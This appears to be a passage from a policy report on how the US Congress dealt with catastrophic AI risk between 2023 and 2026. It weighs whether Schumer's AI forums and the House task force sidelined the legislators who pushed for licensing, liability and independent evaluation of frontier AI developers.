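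Democrats won both chambers in November, and catastrophic risk became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer. At a news conference on 19 November, Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards, legal liability for AI companies and changes to Senate procedure to stop powerful corporate interests from holding up bills indefinitely. He said that, compared with the risks of AI, "the Senate moves like a glacier", according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026).

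Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates the same day. He credited Schumer with the party's election gains but complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the next leader to have a plan from the first day, covering independent evaluation, cyber and biological risks, and accountability for companies. He also asked them to consider a select committee on AI with real power and resources, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Recursive self-improvement may be easier to define than superintelligence, but a regulator would still have to decide how much an AI system may help build its successor.

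Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reported that he would move bipartisan bills through the Senate, strengthen existing committees' oversight of AI and set up a bipartisan joint committee. Unlike Schumer's 2023 group, a joint committee would include members of both chambers. In the House, the Democrats' victory also met the condition Lieu had set for his own proposed select committee.

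## Did the leadership processes marginalize those legislators?

Hickenlooper, Van Hollen and Lieu all responded to the alarms of 2026 by proposing new congressional bodies for AI, so they evidently didn't think special bodies had been the mistake of 2023 and 2024. Some critics of Schumer's forums did think so. Their most serious complaint is that party leaders took AI away from the committees and so sidelined the risk champions, the legislators who wanted binding rules on catastrophic risk.

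### What counts as marginalization

A process marginalizes a legislator, intentionally or not, if it gives them less access or influence than the ordinary committee route would have. Access means being able to question witnesses and put a proposal before the people who decide. Influence means changing what those people do.

Marginalization is hard to show because committees never take up most bills. A failed proposal is evidence of it only if the proposal would have gone further without the leaders' process. Four other outcomes can look like marginalization.

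| What happened | How to recognize it | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Leaders keep a legislator out of the room | None in the Senate, where every senator could attend |
| Dilution | Leaders let someone speak, but among so many others that it makes little difference | Harris and Raskin, who shared the first forum with 29 other guests |
| Co-optation | A legislator accepts a post and softens his demands in return | The suspicion about Lieu |
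| Losing the argument | Colleagues hear the case and reject it | Schumer, if the doomsday forum reassured him |

Exclusion, dilution and co-optation can each marginalize a legislator, but only if a committee would have treated that legislator better. Losing an argument does not count as marginalization, because it can happen just as easily in a committee.

### The charge, step by step

The whole argument needs four claims:

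1. Party leaders controlled the main route by which an AI bill could become law.
2. The process they created put innovation first.
3. Risk champions had less access or influence in that process than committees would have given them.
4. This loss made their proposals less likely to pass.

The claim that these legislators lost access and influence matters most, because that is what marginalization means. Putting innovation first would help explain why leaders sidelined them, but a process devoted to safety could also have sidelined them if other senators had run it. If their proposals had no better chance in committee, the loss of influence hurt the legislators but not their cause.

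### How far leaders controlled the route

Schumer set the Senate's floor schedule, and committees waited months for his group's priorities. In April 2024, one Senate staffer told Axios that the roadmap was like "a green light that is being delayed" when committees already knew what they could tackle. The Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation* had warned in July 2023 that Schumer could hold up major bills while senators learned about the technology.

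Van Hollen made a related point in 2026 when he challenged Schumer for the leadership. He named the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as a bill that deserved full Senate consideration, Giella reported. The Judiciary Committee had approved the antitrust bill in 2022 with votes from both parties, but Schumer never brought it to the floor.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), a study of the House, that a majority party's most reliable power is keeping bills it dislikes off the floor. On this theory, leaders don't have to defeat a licensing bill if they can leave licensing off the list of subjects for committees to work on. A committee chair who doesn't expect a bill to get floor time has good reason to mark up a different one.

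However, the Commerce Committee lost much of spring 2024 to problems that had little to do with the roadmap. It postponed or rescheduled three markups that included AI or telecom bills, because of an aviation bill, members' other commitments and a dispute over radio spectrum (Axios, 2024). Cruz, Budd and J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, blamed Schumer for the delays, but Cruz also said that "it is the chairman that controls the markup". Vance complained that good bills had come out of Commerce and never received a vote. Schumer's spokeswoman replied that he was working with Cantwell to get the committee's AI bills out as quickly as possible.

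Leaders therefore controlled floor action and had some influence over the timetable, while committees still chose their own hearings and markups. Leaders had more control in the House, where the Speaker has more power over the floor. But Johnson never had to use that power to block a binding rule on extreme risks in 2023 or 2024, because no committee reported one.

### Would committees have put innovation first anyway?

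The label "innovation-first" mostly fits the leaders' processes in both chambers, but it is less clear that committees would have acted differently. Hickenlooper's Commerce subcommittee had no roadmap to follow when it held its AI hearing in September 2023, yet it still left discussion of catastrophic risk largely to the hearing Blumenthal and Hawley held the same day.

In the summer of 2024, the day after two committees approved AI bills, Schumer told the Senate that at least five good ones had advanced in two weeks. He praised the bills from Commerce and Homeland Security for preparing workers and "helping innovation lead the way". The other three dealt with deepfakes in elections and in sexual images. As he described them, none would have restricted what a frontier developer could build or release.

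By then the committees were partly following the roadmap, so these bills are weaker evidence than the 2023 hearing. Still, a preference for innovation seems to have been common in the Senate rather than imposed by the four hosts.

### Access and influence compared with committees

Blumenthal and Hawley lost little access, because they could question leading experts at their own hearings. According to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*, Blumenthal planned more hearings to help colleagues understand AI so that Congress could act faster. Schumer wanted much the same from his forums, and he could attract a larger audience by inviting Elon Musk. The forums may have drawn attention away from the hearings, but the effect can't have been large after September, when few senators attended the forums.

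The two senators' influence is harder to judge because their own subcommittee, though friendly, is the wrong comparison. It could hold hearings on licensing, but under ordinary procedure a 2023 licensing bill might well have gone to the Commerce Committee, as their 2025 bill did. The top Republican on that committee, Cruz, opposed much milder AI bills.

Romney, Reed, Moran and King have a better case that they were marginalized, because the four hosts left their framework out of the roadmap. Moran sat on the Commerce Committee, so at a markup there he could have offered a version of the framework as an amendment and asked for a vote, and his colleagues would have had to take a position. The roadmap had no markup, and each host had something close to a veto because all four had to agree on the text.

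Alondra Nelson, who had led President Biden's science office, wrote in a statement collected by Miller and Hendrix that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already reduced by compromise. Nelson was mainly worried about civil rights, but the same thing happened to licensing. Sponsors of an ordinary bill ask for what they want and give up parts of it in bargaining. Schumer's group bargained before releasing the roadmap, so licensing was dropped before anyone had to vote against it.

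This is the best evidence of marginalization, although the Romney group may simply have been late. In the month the group published its framework, Axios reported that the hosts had finished or nearly finished the roadmap.

Markey had some access without holding a post. His office told Axios that it had explained his AI priorities to Schumer's office and that committees would keep working on legislation. All of these senators also kept their ordinary rights on the floor. Hawley used his to seek passage of the Section 230 bill, and Cruz's ability to object did not depend on Schumer's forums.

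### Schumer's priorities

Schumer opened the forum on doomsday scenarios by asking every guest about the chance of disaster, then published a roadmap that put research funding first. He could have left the subject off the agenda if he had wanted to suppress it.

Schumer was probably trying to build a coalition. Research funding had bipartisan support, as the CHIPS and Science Act had shown, but only six senators had signed on to the two licensing frameworks for frontier models when the roadmap came out. On this reading, he heard the case for binding rules but gave priority to what he thought could pass. If so, the legislators focused on AI risk lost out to other priorities, as they might have in any committee.

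But Schumer never tested his guess about what could pass. The roadmap didn't request a committee vote on licensing, which would have shown how many senators supported it. The research funding he put first didn't pass either.

### Lieu and the House comparison

House leaders made Lieu co-chair of the task force, so they didn't exclude him. But the task force adopted its report unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, so Lieu endorsed it even though it had no chapter on a danger he had publicly ranked with nuclear war.

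The rest of his record doesn't fit the explanation that he was co-opted. Before the task force, his main idea for regulating AI companies was a commission to advise Congress, so he had no licensing plan to give up. Afterwards he proposed stronger regulation. His 2026 "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had also gained influence in his party, and was on the panel choosing AI policies for a future Democratic majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

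Lieu more likely accepted a modest report so that both parties would agree to it. As co-chair, he had more say over the text than an ordinary committee member would have had.

His co-chair, Obernolte, also shifted his position by sponsoring the Frontier Act with Trahan. The bill would require large developers to explain publicly whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it also proposes audits of frontier developers. Obernolte's task force had recommended neither measure eighteen months earlier.

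The House task force involved committees much more than the Senate hosts did, but its report was weaker on catastrophic risk than the Senate's. This suggests that bypassing committees was not the main reason the subject was neglected.

### The empty seats at the doomsday forum

None of the risk champions appears on the attendance list that Miller compiled for the eighth forum. Any senator could have come, so their absence is poor evidence that leaders excluded them. It is also poor evidence of indifference, because they would have gained little by attending. They could not have spoken, and they could read the guests' written statements instead.

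### The same proposals before and after the forums

If the leaders' process held these proposals back, similar ones should have done better before it began or after it ended. They did not.

| Period | What leaders were doing | Furthest point a binding proposal reached |
|---|---|---|
| January to early September 2023 | Schumer planned the forums | Markey and Lieu introduced the nuclear launch bill; Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline |
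| September 2023 to May 2024 | The hosts held the forums and wrote the roadmap | The Romney group published an outline |
| May 2024 to January 2025 | Committees worked from the roadmap; the House task force wrote its report | The Romney group and Hassan introduced a bill |
| January 2025 to early December 2026 | Republican leaders ran both chambers, and Thune joined talks on a safety bill | The Senate referred Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to Commerce; Thune's talks stalled |

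The nearest earlier success was a December 2022 law sponsored by Gary Peters and Rob Portman, the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. It required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technology. Committee leaders could therefore get a law on the subject passed, but this one required only a study and placed no duty on any company.

After January 2025, Hawley was in the majority and had no roadmap to wait for, which should have helped him in some ways. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents and promised a bill to make companies liable for the agents' attacks, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. By then his evaluation bill with Blumenthal had been in the Commerce Committee for a year. Hawley had called that bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill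 jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

The comparison is imperfect because Cruz had replaced Cantwell as chair of Commerce and Trump opposed new rules. A Democratic Senate without forums might have been more receptive to licensing in 2023. Defenders of the charge can also argue that later failures don't disprove it, because public alarm was high in mid-2023 and a year-long process may have wasted the best moment to act. Axios (2024) found that by December 2024 the mood in Congress had shifted from urgency to a hands-off approach.

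Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their full framework as a bill, which weakens this reply. Schumer could have denied a licensing bill a vote, but he couldn't have stopped the two senators from introducing one. Their colleagues could then have cosponsored it, and committees could have amended it.

Research on leader-run lawmaking is only partly useful here. Oleszek's judgment that task forces usually weaken committees fits the complaints of Senate staff. James Curry and Frances Lee, in *What Is Regular Order Worth?* (2020), compared laws that had followed the usual committee stages with laws that had not, and found no consistent link between skipping those stages and more partisan votes. So committees can lose power without final votes becoming much more partisan. But a study of enacted laws cannot show what happens to ideas that leaders drop along the way, as they did with licensing.

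### A leader-run process with different contents

In 2026, Majority Leader Thune also took part in a small private negotiation, with Cruz and Klobuchar. Roll Call reported in September that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, was not taking part, although she had given feedback earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal were not among the three senators running the talks.

But the contents were much closer to what the risk champions wanted. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators discussed requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. That would have shifted some of the burden of proof to developers, as Bengio and Russell had asked. Evidently, a leader-run process can leave out the risk champions and still take up much of their agenda.

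Aides told Roll Call that the new bill also built on committee work from the previous Congress, when Thune and Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee. But Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had not agreed on the text and that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

Some of the legislators focused on AI risk had a clearer success with an ordinary floor amendment. Hawley publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, and Markey joined Cantwell, Blackburn and Susan Collins in sponsoring the amendment that removed it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Removing the moratorium kept state safety laws possible, but removing a provision from a bill is far easier than passing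 a new federal rule.

### Other reasons the proposals failed

Only seven senators put their names to the two licensing frameworks or the December 2024 bill, far short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The 2025 evaluation bill started with two sponsors and had three by the spring of 2026. These counts may understate support, because some senators may have held back in 2023 while they waited for Schumer, and the frameworks were outlines, which have no formal cosponsors. But more than two years after the roadmap was published, Roll Call found that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

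Several Senate committees shared jurisdiction over AI, and Axios named Commerce, Intelligence, Homeland Security and Judiciary as the most relevant. Supporters of binding rules held their hearings in Judiciary and Homeland Security, but both of their bills on extreme risks went to Commerce. Frazier gives this fragmentation as a reason for Schumer's group, since committees often lack the flexibility to handle a subject that crosses their boundaries. The fragmentation also makes it harder to argue that the leadership processes marginalized these legislators, because the ordinary committee route was already a poor one.

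**Party control and the 2024 election.** In 2023 Rounds said that Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans, was "very supportive" of the group's work, according to Communications Daily, and Schumer called Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker, "very encouraging". In December 2024 Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. His account is self-serving but plausible, since a party about to take over the Senate and the White House had little reason to compromise. The election may explain why the last bills of 2024 failed, but not why nobody had filed a licensing bill for frontier models in 2023.

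**Opposition from Cruz** is the best-documented explanation. Axios reported that Cruz and a few other Republicans kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation at the end of 2024. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had support from both parties and from industry. At the committee markup, Cruz had proposed replacing its text with a ten-year ban on President Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. He succeeded later because a few determined senators can block a bill when time is short. The bill they stopped was for the AI Safety Institute, which relied on voluntary testing, so they could probably have stopped mandatory licenses too.

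Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some AI developers to report their safety tests. There is little evidence that this made members of Congress feel less pressure to legislate. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress did not pass a replacement. There is better evidence that the order gave Republicans a reason to oppose related bills, since Cruz told Axios that he saw those bills as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach.

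OpenSecrets, which compiles federal disclosures, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Together they reported spending over $957 million that year on lobbying across all subjects, and disclosure forms do not show how much of it went to AI.

The totals also don't show which side each organization was on, and OpenAI's chief executive had publicly asked for licenses. Better evidence would be a rule that the hosts dropped after companies opposed it in private, but outsiders can't trace one without transcripts of the forums. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" in her statement to Miller and Hendrix. But companies lobby committees too, so lobbying supports the charge only if leaders were easier to influence than committees.

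A licensing bill would have faced all of these obstacles in committee, except perhaps the executive order. The same obstacles explain why the milder bills failed. The charge of marginalization can't explain those failures, since Schumer supported the milder bills, but it does explain why the stronger proposals died so early. Some of the milder bills got through committee, while licensing never reached a markup.

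### How participants have judged the process

Two former Senate aides defended Schumer's group in The Washington Post's *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*. Tony Samp, who had directed earlier work on AI in the Senate, said critics ignored political realities if they thought someone could "wave a magic wand" and pass a comprehensive law. Reggie Babin, Schumer's former chief counsel, thought the group had achieved its goals. Neither was a neutral judge, because both had since worked as lobbyists. Samp's firm lobbied for OpenAI, and Babin lobbied for Adobe.

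Some of the group's outside critics saw value in educating senators. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Tech Policy Press in 2024 that senators needed a baseline of knowledge to avoid policy mistakes. Alexandra Reeve Givens, a guest at the second forum, found the committees' work "slow and diffuse" and said the real test was whether the four senators would help deliver the guardrails in their roadmap. That Congress ended without passing any guardrails for frontier models.

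Two years later, Raw Story observed that Congress had paid little attention to AI since the closed briefings and that many of the advances senators had learned about were obsolete. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who joined the Senate after the forums, said his colleagues still did not deeply understand what they should do. His complaint somewhat supports Schumer's view that hearings alone were not teaching senators enough. A law firm's selective tracker, Steptoe (2026), listed only one enacted AI bill that May, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

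After the 2026 election, Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Senator Hickenlooper's office proposed a select committee that would work alongside the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight on AI". In the House, Ami Bera had wanted something similar since the day the task force reported. He told NOTUS that leaders should either continue the task force or make it a formal select subcommittee.
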